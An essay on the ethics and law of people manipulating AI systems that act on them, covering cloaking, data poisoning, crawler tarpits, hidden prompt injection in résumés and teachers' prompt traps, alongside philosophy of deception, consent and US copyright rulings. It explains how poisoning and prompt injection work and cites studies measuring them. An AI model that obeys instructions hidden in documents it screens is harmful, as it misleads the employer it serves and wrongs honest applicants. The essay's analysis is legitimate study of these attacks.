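# When Is It Legitimate for People to Manipulate AI Systems That Act on Them?

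## What do people do to AI systems that act on them?

AI systems take in paintings from online portfolios, job applications, faces on the street and the pages of small websites, often without the consent of the people concerned. Some of these people, who otherwise have little in common, alter what a system takes in so that it misreads the material, learns something false from it or reaches a different decision. Whether they are entitled to do this is disputed in both ethics and law.

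Glaze, a program from the SAND Lab at the University of Chicago, cloaks images by changing them slightly so that people see them as before but a model misreads them. Its home page shows cloaked pictures by the comic artist Sarah Andersen and the painter Karla Ortiz. According to *Studying Comics at Scale with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the purpose of cloaking is to stop text-to-image models, which draw pictures from written requests, from mimicking an artist's style. Artists who object have more than income at stake. Of the 15 queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), only one lived mainly from art.

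Some job applicants try to get a better ranking by adding text to their résumés that only software will read, addressed to the AI that the employer uses to screen applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found such text in about 1% of 196,682 résumés, which is a lower bound.

Gergely Nagy runs his own web server. He told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that programs collecting pages for AI companies could "take you offline as a side effect" of copying everything. He wrote Iocaine, a tarpit (a website feature that serves such programs endless worthless pages to waste their time). He says in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* that it cut off about 94% of the bot traffic to his site.

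Andersen, Ortiz, the applicant and Nagy are subjects, meaning people whose work, data, face or application an AI system uses or judges. A developer is an organisation that builds or trains an AI model. A deployer uses an AI system on people, as the employer does in the applicant's case. One company can be both, but often the two are separate, and then it matters which one an act affects. For example, the applicant's hidden text misleads an employer who may have had no part in training the model.

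Resistance to AI systems also harms bystanders. More than 340 local American news sites now limit access by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, according to Bode's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), on the blog Techdirt. The trend began with large publishers who feared that AI companies would collect their articles from the archive. These publishers blocked access without deceiving anyone, but they still harmed historians who find gaps in the record and had no part in building AI.

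### How a model learns, and how it judges

An AI model is a very large set of numbers used to turn an input into an output. To train it, a developer collects examples, runs them through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the numbers reflect patterns in the examples. They normally stay fixed once the model is in use. A deployer then feeds in something new, such as a résumé or a photograph of a face, and the model processes it using those patterns.

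Much of the training material comes from scrapers, also called crawlers, which collect web pages automatically. Websites tolerated search engines' crawlers because search sent them readers, who brought in advertising income. The Star's *As AI data scrapers sap websites' revenues, some fight back* (2025) reports that AI crawlers take the same pages without permission or payment. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* reports that the crawlers' names keep changing and that some companies ignore the file or get around it. The number of requests can also be very large. The AI developer Anthropic's crawler made more than a million in one day to iFixit, a repair company.

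A model can be tricked during training because it learns only from its examples. If the training data contains falsehoods that look like ordinary material, the model is adjusted to fit them too, and no developer can read billions of pages to remove them. People exploit this through data poisoning, which means placing false or altered material where it may enter training data, so that the resulting model works worse or differently.

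People can also exploit weaknesses in AI systems while they are in use. Image models rely on slightly different features than people do, so a change that a person would hardly notice can alter a model's answer. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (Smart, 2021) gives the example of glasses that researchers designed to fool facial recognition. Language models receive their user's instructions and the document under review as one run of text, and they do not reliably keep the two apart. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in a document so that an AI reading it follows that text instead of, or as well as, its user's instructions. The applicant's hidden lines are an example of prompt injection.

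The two stages are not fully separate. As Smart points out, organisations periodically retire a model and train its successor on newer data, so an input to the current model may become a training example for the next. Cloaking also spans both stages. It relies on the same gap between human and machine vision as the glasses do, but cloaking with Glaze is meant to take effect when somebody trains a model on the artist's pictures.

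Whether subjects ever need trickery depends partly on their other options. They can withhold data by blocking trackers or leaving a platform, and sometimes they do this together in what Smart calls a data strike. They can also object openly. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those responsible for an AI system, through complaints, lawsuits, protests and campaigns. British students, for example, forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had set their A-level grades. The paper distinguishes such contestation from "algorithmic resistance", in which people work around a system, usually without calling anyone to account. The distinction is sound, but one person can do both. Andersen and Ortiz, whose cloaked pictures appear on the Glaze site, also sued the image-model developer Stability AI in 2023.

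### Four aims

Engineers tend to sort these acts by technique. Sorting them by what the person is trying to bring about gives four groups.

Some people want to keep an AI system from reading them, as with the cloaked painting and the glasses. They need the system to fail only in their own case, and it can still work perfectly for everyone else.

Others want to degrade a model. Nightshade, from the same Chicago group as Glaze, alters images so that they poison models whose developers scrape them without consent for training. The idea has since spread to text. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes ShieldFont, a typeface that its designers offer as a way to pollute unauthorised training. The damage may reach well beyond the developer who scraped the material, since the output of such tools has already turned up in a public training dataset.

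An applicant who hides text in a résumé for the screening software is trying to steer a decision. To do that, the applicant needs the software to read the résumé and keep working.

The last aim is to reveal that someone used AI. A teacher who suspects that students are having a chatbot write their essays might set a prompt trap, which is a prompt injection meant to expose the use of AI rather than change the AI's decision. The target is then the person who passed off a machine's work as their own. Teachers have power over students, so the person doing the tricking is not always the weaker party.

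Aim is a better basis for judgment than technique because people use tarpits and similar traps for self-protection, sabotage, commerce and research. 404 Media reports that the pseudonymous creator of Nepenthes, an early tarpit against AI crawlers, offers the same program for "defensive" use, to keep crawlers from a site's real pages, and for "offensive" use, to waste AI companies' computing power. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, sells a similar service called AI Labyrinth. According to *Scraping the Web?*, it feeds decoy pages to bots that ignore requests to stay out. Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* explains that publishers and online shops have begun to try decoys in the hope of making mass scraping too expensive. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes an experiment in deliberately attracting bots, inspired by Nepenthes and other bot traps.

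The usual moral tests, necessity and proportionality, also can't be applied until someone has said which wrong the act was supposed to avert. An act is necessary if no less harmful means would have averted that wrong, and proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive compared with the wrong averted. For example, making a picture that misleads a model may be a modest step if the aim is to protect an artist's style, but reckless if the aim is to punish an industry.

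One might object that aims are private and usually mixed, and they are indeed often mixed. Nagy wanted his bandwidth back, but Ars Technica describes Iocaine as also an attempt to poison the crawlers' data. In *Messing with bots*, the blogger Herman admits to "righteous anger" and to having fun, yet he directs his junk pages only at bots that break the rules. He also keeps the pages off projects he cares about, for fear that a search engine will take them for spam. Members of the Dazzle Club walked the streets of London in make-up designed to confuse facial recognition, and Smart says their real purpose was to protest against police use of it. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) quotes a definition of the term that leaves out motive, and he doubts that poisoning or hijacked prompts amount to resistance against the exploitation of creative work.

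Wilkowski's doubt is a good reason not to take people's descriptions of themselves at face value. We can still sort acts by their aims, because an aim is more than a feeling and shows in what would have to happen for the act to succeed. Cloaking succeeds once nobody can copy the style, even if the model is otherwise excellent, while poisoning succeeds only if the model gets worse. Nightshade is therefore poisoning by this test, although what it does to a picture looks much like cloaking. The test cannot settle whether an act is justified, since people are responsible for harms they could foresee as well as those they intend.

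### How common are these acts?

Nobody has counted these acts. The closest measure is a count of online discussion about them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, collected 931,640 posts written between November 2022 and June 2026 in 25 Reddit communities. Twenty-one of the communities were "polarised", meaning that they exist to oppose AI, support it or argue about it. The other four were large general forums about AI.

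The researchers searched all the posts for known tools and practices, which left 23,913 candidates. A language model then picked out 3,312 posts that described an "action" against AI, split almost evenly between the polarised and the general communities. On a sample, its choices agreed closely with those of human coders. A post counted if it proposed, shared, announced, asked how to use or seriously discussed a tool or practice, so the person posting had not necessarily used one.

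In the polarised communities, 936 of 1,678 actions (55.8%) targeted crawling or training data, and 564 of those concerned cloaking. Poisoning accounted for 151 of all 3,312 actions (4.6%). That share is probably too low for this report's purposes, because the researchers counted most posts about Nightshade, the tool mentioned most often (465 times), as cloaking. Counting them as poisoning could make the share several times larger. In the general communities, 924 of 1,634 actions were about detecting AI output, mainly text and often in schoolwork. Most of this detection relied on software and involved no trick.

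Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the people who post about such actions are the ones who make these forums unpleasant. After adjusting for number of posts and main community, they found that people who had posted about an action had about 31% lower odds than others of having posted something toxic, roughly meaning rude enough to drive others out of a discussion (odds ratio 0.69). Without the adjustment, the pattern is reversed, with 27.4% of people who posted about an action also posting something toxic, against 11.4% of all people who posted. This is because most people post only once, and those who post a lot have more chances to do both. The researchers suggest that many action posts simply pass on information about a tool. The result reveals little about anyone's motives, but it is evidence against the idea that resisters are mainly abusive posters.

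Reddit shows only part of what people do to these systems. Artists also gather on X and Discord, which the study did not cover, and people who join a forum devoted to arguing about AI are unlikely to be typical of those whom AI affects. Actual use of the tools is even harder to observe. Among 465 discussion threads about nine tools, 57 contained a claim that somebody had used one. Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days, but that figure doesn't measure how many pictures people poisoned with it. The search caught nearly every post about cloaking and tarpits but only about 9% of those about opting out of training, which seldom name a tool. None of the study's categories of named tools covers applicants who hide text in résumés, and those applicants have good reason not to announce it.

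## Can a machine be deceived, and who is wronged when it is?

Words such as "trick" and "mislead" normally describe something one person does to another. If software cannot be deceived, cloaking a painting might seem no worse than locking a door. But if software can be deceived, or if deceiving it is a way of deceiving the people behind it, then the deception needs a justification.

### Lying, deceiving and manipulating

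*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys how philosophers distinguish lying from deceiving. On the traditional view, to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief, knowing or believing it to be false. Deception therefore has to succeed, while a lie need not be believed. Deception also needs no statement, since someone can pack a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief. The philosopher Thomas Carson does not think lying requires an intention to deceive. On his definition, you lie when you say something false, which you do not believe, in a setting where you guarantee its truth. A frightened witness who gives false testimony would therefore be lying even if she expected nobody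 to believe it.

By these definitions, a cloaked painting is not a lie, because it states nothing. An instruction hidden in a résumé is not a lie either, because a command is not a statement, although people can deceive by giving commands. A false answer on an application form is a lie by both definitions, provided that there is someone to lie to.

Scraping resembles another of Mahon's cases. Two criminals suspect that the FBI is listening to their telephone calls, and one tells the other a false time for a pick-up so that the agents will hear it. On the traditional definition, he does not lie to the agents, because he is not addressing them, but he may well deceive them. Much the same is true of an artist who posts a cloaked picture that a company then scrapes. Several philosophers in Mahon's survey think lying differs from other deception because the liar invites you to trust their word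 and then betrays that trust. The artist never invited the company to trust them, which is some reason to think that cloaking, if it is wrong at all, is a lesser wrong than a false declaration.

Manipulation is harder to define. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each leaves out clear cases. Nagging tricks nobody, and peer pressure is seldom hidden. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no strict definition will work and that the idea centres on a metaphor of operating a person as if they were a mechanism. This explains why the word is a reproach when the target is a person, although a pilot can manipulate the controls of a plane without doing anything wrong. Saying that someone manipulated an AI system therefore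 leaves open whether they wronged anybody.

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, even when its target is human. Noggle gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On the view he finds most plausible, there is a presumption against manipulation, but some settings remove it altogether, as with a feint in a football match, and in others weightier considerations can override it. If the presumption is overridden rather than removed, the interrogator still has a reason to prefer an honest method that would work as well.

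### A test that leaves minds out

The ordinary definition of deception requires a false belief, and people dispute whether software has beliefs. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) is sceptical, arguing that ChatGPT cannot lie because it has no concept of truth, except perhaps "what most commonly occurs in the data". That argument is about whether machines can lie, but it seems to apply to whether they can be deceived as well, since something with no grasp of truth can hardly hold a false belief.

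Computer scientists have a definition that avoids this dispute. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, adopt it from Ward and colleagues. One party deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

- the first party intentionally causes the second's decision or action;
- the second accepts the claim, which is false;
- the first does not itself operate as though the claim were true.

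Here, a system "accepts" a claim if it acts differently depending on whether the claim is true or false, which researchers can check by changing the inputs. Starace and colleagues use the definition to classify research on AI that deceives, but it also allows for the machine to be the one deceived.

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit on a government website and states that she cannot climb stairs, which she knows is false. Software scores her answers and recommends an award, and an official approves it. If she had answered truthfully, the software would have recommended a refusal. By this definition she deceived the software, because she deliberately caused it to recommend the award on the basis of a false statement.

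Other acts are harder to classify as deception. A hidden instruction gives the software an order rather than a false claim about the world, so it counts as deception only if we say that the software accepts something false about who gave the order. People who poison training data may have no particular decision in mind. Mahon reports the view that implanting a false belief by operating on someone's brain is not deception, because the victim never receives any misleading evidence. Poisoned examples change the numbers inside a model, but they do so through the process by which the model normally learns from evidence, so poisoning seems closer to giving someone a forged textbook than to operating on their brain.

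A functional definition of deception that leaves out minds also covers very simple devices. If someone holds a hot cup against a thermostat, it will switch off the heating, acting on the falsehood that the room is warm. If this counts as deception, it still gives the thermostat no grievance, though the people left cold in the next room may have one. The definition can establish that the machine acted on a falsehood, but to find out whether anyone was wronged, we have to look at who depends on the machine.

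### One false answer, three possible victims

The benefits agency is the obvious victim. Mahon notes that, on the traditional definition of lying, people cannot lie to something they believe to be a robot, but they can lie to other people through it. A bank customer does this by entering false answers at a cash machine, and a claimant can do the same to the agency's staff through its form. If she also signed a declaration that her answers were true, she guaranteed their truth to the agency in Carson's sense, even if a machine read them first.

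Whether the claimant deceives the official depends on how he uses the software. Noggle's entry discusses a case devised by Joel Rudinow, in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal. He fools a police officer, who brings him in. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. An official who trusts the software's recommendation is deceived, like the officer. If he doubts it but has no authority to depart from it, he is in the psychiatrist's position, and the agency still pays, but the claimant has gamed his rules without deceiving him.

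Her false answers may also harm other claimants and the public, although she did not deceive them, since she told them nothing. If the budget is fixed, an award to her may mean a refusal for someone else. If it is not, an agency that discovers false answers may demand more proof from everyone, including people too ill to gather it. If the agency trains its next model on past claims, that model may assess honest claimants by patterns that false answers helped to form. The interests of these other people matter especially when the agency is at fault. If its software unfairly disregards her real illness and she exaggerates to get what she is owed, the agency's fault may answer its own complaint against her, but not the complaint of another claimant who loses a place.

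Whether the software is a third victim depends on what makes deception wrong. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework of reasons why influence may be unethical, notes that algorithms can also be subject to secretive influence, for instance through data poisoning. But it treats influence as an ethical problem when the target is a person or "otherwise deserving of moral consideration". On one view, software is neither. If a model has no grasp of truth, as *The Human and the Mechanical* argues of ChatGPT, it has no judgement to corrupt. The philosopher Alan Donagan likewise defined lying as something that can be done only to a fully responsible and rational person.

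The opposite view can start from the same idea of rationality. In the tradition of Immanuel Kant, deception is wrong because it overrides a being's capacity to choose its ends by reason. That account doesn't depend on having a human body or being able to suffer, so a lie would wrong an AI that had this capacity even if the lie did it no harm. An intermediate view is also possible. A dog cannot be lied to on the traditional definition, but someone who lures it into a trap deceives it and wrongs it, because the trap hurts. An AI with interests but no rational agency could be wronged in the same way.

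None of this shows that deceiving the scoring software about the stairs wrongs it. The software loses nothing from a mistaken award, and we have no reason to think it chooses its own ends. The sceptical argument is weaker for more capable models, since its premise is that ChatGPT in 2024 could only reproduce its data. If a model did have moral standing, it would be more like an innocent clerk than like the employer who put it to work. A grievance against the employer would then do little to justify wronging the model.

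### Lying to someone who is doing wrong

Most people who trick an AI system believe that somebody on the other side wronged them first. The best-known argument about deceiving a wrongdoer began when the French writer Benjamin Constant objected that a strict duty of truthfulness would oblige you to tell a murderer where your friend is hiding. He argued that we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

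Kant replied in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797) that the duty to tell the truth holds even when a murderer asks where your friend is. He granted that the lie does not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer. But he argued that it wrongs humanity in general, because it helps to make people's declarations worthless and so undermines all rights that rest on contracts. He also held the liar responsible for the consequences. If you say that your friend is out, and he has slipped away unnoticed, the murderer may leave and meet him in the street.

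Timmermann (2025) writes in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* that Kant's essay on lying to a murderer has scared more students off his moral theory than anything else he wrote. An absolute rule against lying is very hard to accept, since people can still rely on contracts despite a great many lies. But Kant was right to separate the question of whether a wrongdoer can complain about a lie from whether everyone else can. An AI company may have forfeited any claim to accurate pictures, but other people who rely on the web being roughly what it seems have not.

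Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, defends lying to a murderer who hides his purpose, on largely Kantian grounds. One of Kant's tests rules out any method that would stop working if everybody used it. Lies usually fail this test, because nobody would believe them if everyone lied. But a lie to this murderer passes, because he thinks you don't know who he is and so would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. He has put himself in a "morally unprotected position" by his own deception. Korsgaard adds that he is trying to use your honesty as a tool, and that you may resist lies with lies as you may resist force with force. She still thinks that lying would have no place in an ideal world, but she argues that we need special principles for dealing with evil, and that these should keep the ideal as their goal.

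Under Korsgaard's argument, a site owner may use decoys against a company that deceives them by disguising its crawler as an ordinary reader to get past a request to stay away. The argument does not help against a company that announces its crawler by name, or an employer that tells applicants about its screening software, because neither has deceived anyone. Korsgaard is explicit that people lose protection because of their methods, not their purposes, so an illustrator cannot rely on her argument just because they think image generators will ruin the profession.

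Korsgaard also discusses a philanthropist who pretends to be conducting a survey to find people who deserve his money. You know what he is doing and could get some of the money by lying. Her argument does not forbid the lie, but she finds no good reason to tell it and thinks it better to say that you have seen through him. She assumes that the exchange takes place outside an institutional context and that you have not sworn to your answers. The benefits claimant is dealing with an institution and may well have signed a declaration, so Korsgaard's argument would not clearly cover her even if the agency kept quiet about how its software scores people.

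*Lying, Deception and Kant* raises a further objection by considering people who plant false physical evidence, such as a hat, of where they are hiding. If everyone did this, pursuers would stop believing such evidence, and a murderer who saw a hat would shoot everywhere except under it. The trick also treats the pursuer as an automaton, just as a lie does. On this argument, Korsgaard's solution fails here, so Kant would have to condemn wordless deception too.

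AI developers resemble the open pursuer, since they know that some artists alter their pictures. But cloaking doesn't necessarily fail Kant's test, because if every artist cloaked and developers responded by discarding all cloaked pictures, the artists would have what they wanted. Data poisoning is different, because it works only while the developer fails to notice it. Hidden text that raises an applicant's ranking gives no advantage once every applicant uses it.

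In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok asked for more than a method that would still work if everyone used it. She wanted liars to look for a truthful alternative first, and then to ask whether they could defend their reasons publicly to reasonable people. Kant's own publicity criterion, as Korsgaard applies it, is whether you could announce your plan without defeating it. A swindler with a robust enough scheme might pass that test and still have no reasons that anyone else should accept. The result of Bok's test depends heavily on the audience. A forum of angry illustrators would approve almost anything done to an AI company, so the audience has to include people who depend on the system. The claimant who exaggerates would have to defend herself to the other claimants as well as to her friends.

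### When the other party is careless or automated

Many organisations that use AI on people are unlike the murderer. The benefits agency may simply have bought software without checking whether it copes with illnesses that come and go. Some accounts of manipulation in Noggle's entry cover a kind of carelessness. Marcia Baron thinks that a person can manipulate by aiming to get their way while being reckless about how. On such a view, a company might count as a manipulator if its chatbot misleads customers because nobody took care over its design. But the agency is making a bad decision about the claimant, not influencing her choices, so Korsgaard's point about deceivers does not apply.

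According to Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius thought that a false statement is a lie only if it violates the hearer's right to judge freely, and that the hearer can lose this right when an innocent person's life, "or something equal to it", is at stake. This exception might cover a claimant who would otherwise go without food or medicine, but it would be a stretch to apply it to a job applicant who would otherwise be ranked lower. Critics complain that such definitions excuse lies too easily by declaring that they were never lies. It seems better to call such a statement a lie and ask whether it was justified, because that keeps people looking for honest alternatives.

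Honesty is also more likely to work with a careless party than with a malicious one. Korsgaard remarks that telling the murderer you know what he is up to would be the best way to deal with him too, if it could work. An agency that has made a mistake may correct it when someone points it out. If it carries on regardless, its carelessness begins to look like a choice, and the case for waiting politely gets weaker.

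Automation raises a different difficulty, since there may be no official reading the form. Korsgaard says that a deceiver works the victim's reason "like a machine". If that is the whole wrong, a decision about which no person reasons seems to lack a victim. Sophie Gibert, whose view Noggle also discusses, holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On her account, automation changes little in the benefits case, because the agency still pays out money on terms it never agreed to. Her account seems to explain that case better, whatever the law says about defrauding a machine, because someone who cheats a ticket machine has cheated the railway. An unattended scraper is a harder case, because on her account deceiving it wrongs the company that runs it only if the company was entitled to accurate pictures.

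Automation can also leave people without an honest way to make their case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation notes that people in subordinate positions often manipulate others because they cannot pursue their ends openly, and cites an account of prisoners' manipulation as a low-key way of fighting back. Having little power does not by itself justify deceiving anyone. But a claimant who can reach only a web form, and has a condition the form does not list, has a better excuse than one who could have telephoned and explained it to a person.

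## Did people consent to what the AI does with them?

On Gibert's account, whether cloaking wrongs a company depends on what the company was entitled to, and a company can become entitled to something when people agree to hand it over. The painter Karla Ortiz does not think she agreed to anything. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) quotes what she told the New York Times about Glaze: "We're taking our consent back."

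Consent changes what other people may do. For example, it makes a surgeon's cut treatment rather than assault. But consent has this effect only if the person knows roughly what they are agreeing to, has a real choice, and can refuse without facing unreasonable consequences.

Hardly anyone has explicitly agreed to the use of their work in AI, so a developer who claims agreement usually has to rely on tacit consent, which people give by acting or by keeping quiet. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in 1976 that silence counts as consent only when people know that objections are appropriate, have time and a reasonably easy way to object, and would not suffer badly for objecting. For example, the chair of a meeting has the members' consent if they are asked for objections and raise none, but not if the chair asks after they have all left.

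An illustrator who put a portfolio online in 2012 could not have objected to its use in image generators, because nobody had built one. An illustrator who posts today knows that scrapers will probably come, but has not agreed to it, just as someone who walks through a district known for pickpockets has not agreed to be robbed. Illustrators also need clients to see their work, so refusing by staying offline would lose them business.

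Accepting terms of service looks more like agreement, since the user clicks a button. But few people read the terms, and most who did would learn little about AI training from a general clause about improving the service. Anyone who objects to that clause has to give up the platform and the access it gives them to friends or customers. Users also accept the terms only for themselves, so a friend who appears in an uploaded photograph hasn't agreed to anything. A platform could get real consent by asking about AI training separately and letting people who refuse keep their accounts.

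Some employers tell applicants that software will rank them, so the information may be there. What applicants often lack is the choice. David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man whom others carried onto a ship asleep, and who can leave only by jumping into the sea. An applicant can at least look for an employer who reads applications by hand, but that helps little if most employers in the trade use similar software. (Academic reviewers who accept a conference's rules on AI have more freedom, since they can decline to review.)

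However, missing consent matters only where consent was required, and an employer does not need consent for everything it does with an application. For example, a tired recruiter may skim applicants' letters without asking them. If software ranks an applicant unfairly, the applicant can object to the unfairness even after consenting to the software's use.

### What a setting allows

Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity offers a way to tell which uses do. She argues that every social setting has norms about what kind of information may be passed on, about whom, by whom, to whom, and on what terms. A patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem on the understanding that the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Passing on information in a way that breaks the setting's norms violates privacy, even if the information was never secret.

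The theory explains why "it was public anyway" is a weak defence. Passers-by may see a woman's face on the street, but they do not normally learn her name and address from it, as they can with facial recognition. The theory is less helpful to the job applicant. The applicant sends a résumé for the employer to judge, and using software to judge it arguably fits that purpose. But if the software supplier keeps the résumé to train its next product, the information has gone somewhere the applicant had no reason to expect.

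One difficulty is that norms change. If they were only whatever people have come to expect, companies could create a new norm by scraping for long enough. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, but accepts a new practice if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Search engines' crawlers could plausibly pass that test, because they sent readers to the sites they copied. It is harder to justify a crawler that collects pictures for a product that competes with the people who drew them.

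### Is training on someone's art theft?

Many artists make a stronger claim, that image generators steal from them. Goetze, who sympathises, first sets aside several things that "theft" might mean. It is not a heist, because the artist still has the picture. Models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which could amount to plagiarism, but this is uncommon. Imitating a living artist's style is common, and the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski says that demand for his work fell after it became easy. But human beginners imitate styles too. Goetze concludes that the central charge is theft of labour, and supports it with an argument from John Locke's account of property. It runs roughly as follows:

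1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. Someone who mixes their labour with materials they have a right to use owns the result.
3. Artists make their works by labouring on materials that are open to everyone, such as ideas, stories and techniques. So they own those works.
4. Developers use the works to build image generators without the artists' permission.
5. Using what someone else owns without permission is a kind of theft.

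Goetze compares the developer to a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain. The baker does real work but has no right to the grain.

One objection is that artists also learn by studying and borrowing from each other, mostly without asking, so the argument would make nearly all art theft. Goetze replies that AI training differs from human borrowing in two ways. First, artists share their work under a norm that lets other people draw inspiration from it, but no such norm covers mass copying to build a model, so developers have to ask. Second, training has unfair effects. Locke allowed people to take from what is common only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Goetze thinks image generators break the spirit of this rule by flooding the market at a speed no human borrower could match, which benefits companies that are already rich.

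The reply about norms is convincing, but it depends little on Locke. The developer differs from the art student in having broken the terms on which artists shared their work, which is Nissenbaum's complaint rather than a complaint about stolen property. The reply about unfair effects identifies a serious grievance, but not one about consent. Goetze accepts that the unfairness would remain even if developers paid royalties. A generator trained entirely on pictures whose makers had agreed could damage illustrators' livelihoods just as badly.

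Defenders of AI training answer that learning from public work is not taking it. Sag (2026) makes a legal version of this argument in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither side in the case. Sag argues that copying as a technical step is lawful if it does not convey the author's original expression to a new audience and does no significant harm to the market for the work. Sag adds that licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, replies that robust markets for AI training licences already exist.

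The learning argument answers the charge of "theft" well, since the artist loses neither the picture nor the credit for it, but it is weaker against the point about norms. Goetze borrows an example from Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who point out that secretly copying someone's notes is wrong even though the owner keeps them and the copying may do some good.

### What American courts had decided by late 2026

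In the United States, the dispute depends largely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the market, and they have not agreed on how the doctrine applies to AI.

In 2025, district courts in separate cases against Anthropic and Meta ruled that training language models on books was fair use. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that the ruling for Meta was based on a record with no evidence of market harm, so authors who can produce such evidence might have a stronger case.

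The first appeals court to rule on AI training, however, decided against the developer on 29 September 2026, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The start-up Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on summaries of court opinions from Westlaw, a rival service. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court held that both companies used the summaries for the same ultimate purpose, helping researchers find relevant law. Ross could have written its training questions from about ten million free court opinions, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

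Ross's product only retrieved existing text, so the ruling does not settle the law for systems that generate text or pictures. An illustrator could still use its reasoning to argue that an image generator has the same purpose as the pictures it was trained on, which is to supply pictures. Not all creators welcome the decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use.

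The largest case, which writers and newspapers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft, was still awaiting a decision on fair use in November 2026. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Publishers and unions of actors and writers backed the plaintiffs, while library associations and digital-rights groups backed the companies. OpenAI also quotes a brief from the US government in its support (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). In Andersen and Ortiz's case against Stability AI and other image companies, the hearing that could decide the main claims is due on 29 September 2027, more than four years after they sued (PayAuthors, 2026, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*).

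None of these cases could show that artists consented. Fair use is a defence for people who had no permission, so a company that wins on it has shown only that the law did not require consent.

### How people refuse, and who obeys

People who do not want AI companies to use their pages can say so by attaching a notice to an individual picture, forbidding scraping in a site's terms, or listing unwelcome crawlers in robots.txt, a file dating from 1994 that crawlers follow voluntarily. Cloudflare has added a line to its customers' robots.txt files that, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), states separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training. Site owners can also enforce their wishes by blocking crawlers. An artist whose portfolio is on someone else's platform usually cannot edit the file or block crawlers.

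Many sites refuse AI crawlers, though the counts cover different parts of the web and can't be combined into one figure. Zhang and colleagues cite research on C4, a large collection of web text for training models, which found that more than 28% of its most actively maintained and important sources became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* describes studies in which refusals in robots.txt surged and then grew more slowly, while a small but rising number of sites invited AI crawlers. Reputable news sites refuse far more often than sites that spread misinformation, so a developer who respects refusals may end up with worse material. That gives developers a reason to pay for good sources, but they still don't have permission to use the sites that refuse.

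*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurement of whether bots obey robots.txt. The researchers logged visits to 36 websites at their university over 40 days in early 2025, including visits by 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, they tested three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter. AI assistants and AI data scrapers were neither the most nor the least compliant, but AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. In an earlier and much smaller study, however, all six AI bots whose operators had promised compliance respected the file.

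Kim and colleagues also found that some of the violations came from impostors using the names of reputable bots. A site owner who sees a crawler with a well-known company's name break the rules may therefore blame the wrong company.

Many chatbots also fetch pages while answering a question, and refusal works badly there too. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that gave each visiting scraper different facts, such as a different home town for the same invented person. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot named a town that only one scraper had seen, the answer probably came from that scraper. Many of the chatbots' requests looked like they came from a person using an ordinary browser. The chatbots also often repeated facts that the researchers had given only to search engines' scrapers. Once a page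 was in a search index, refusing in robots.txt or even taking the site offline did little to keep it out of the answers.

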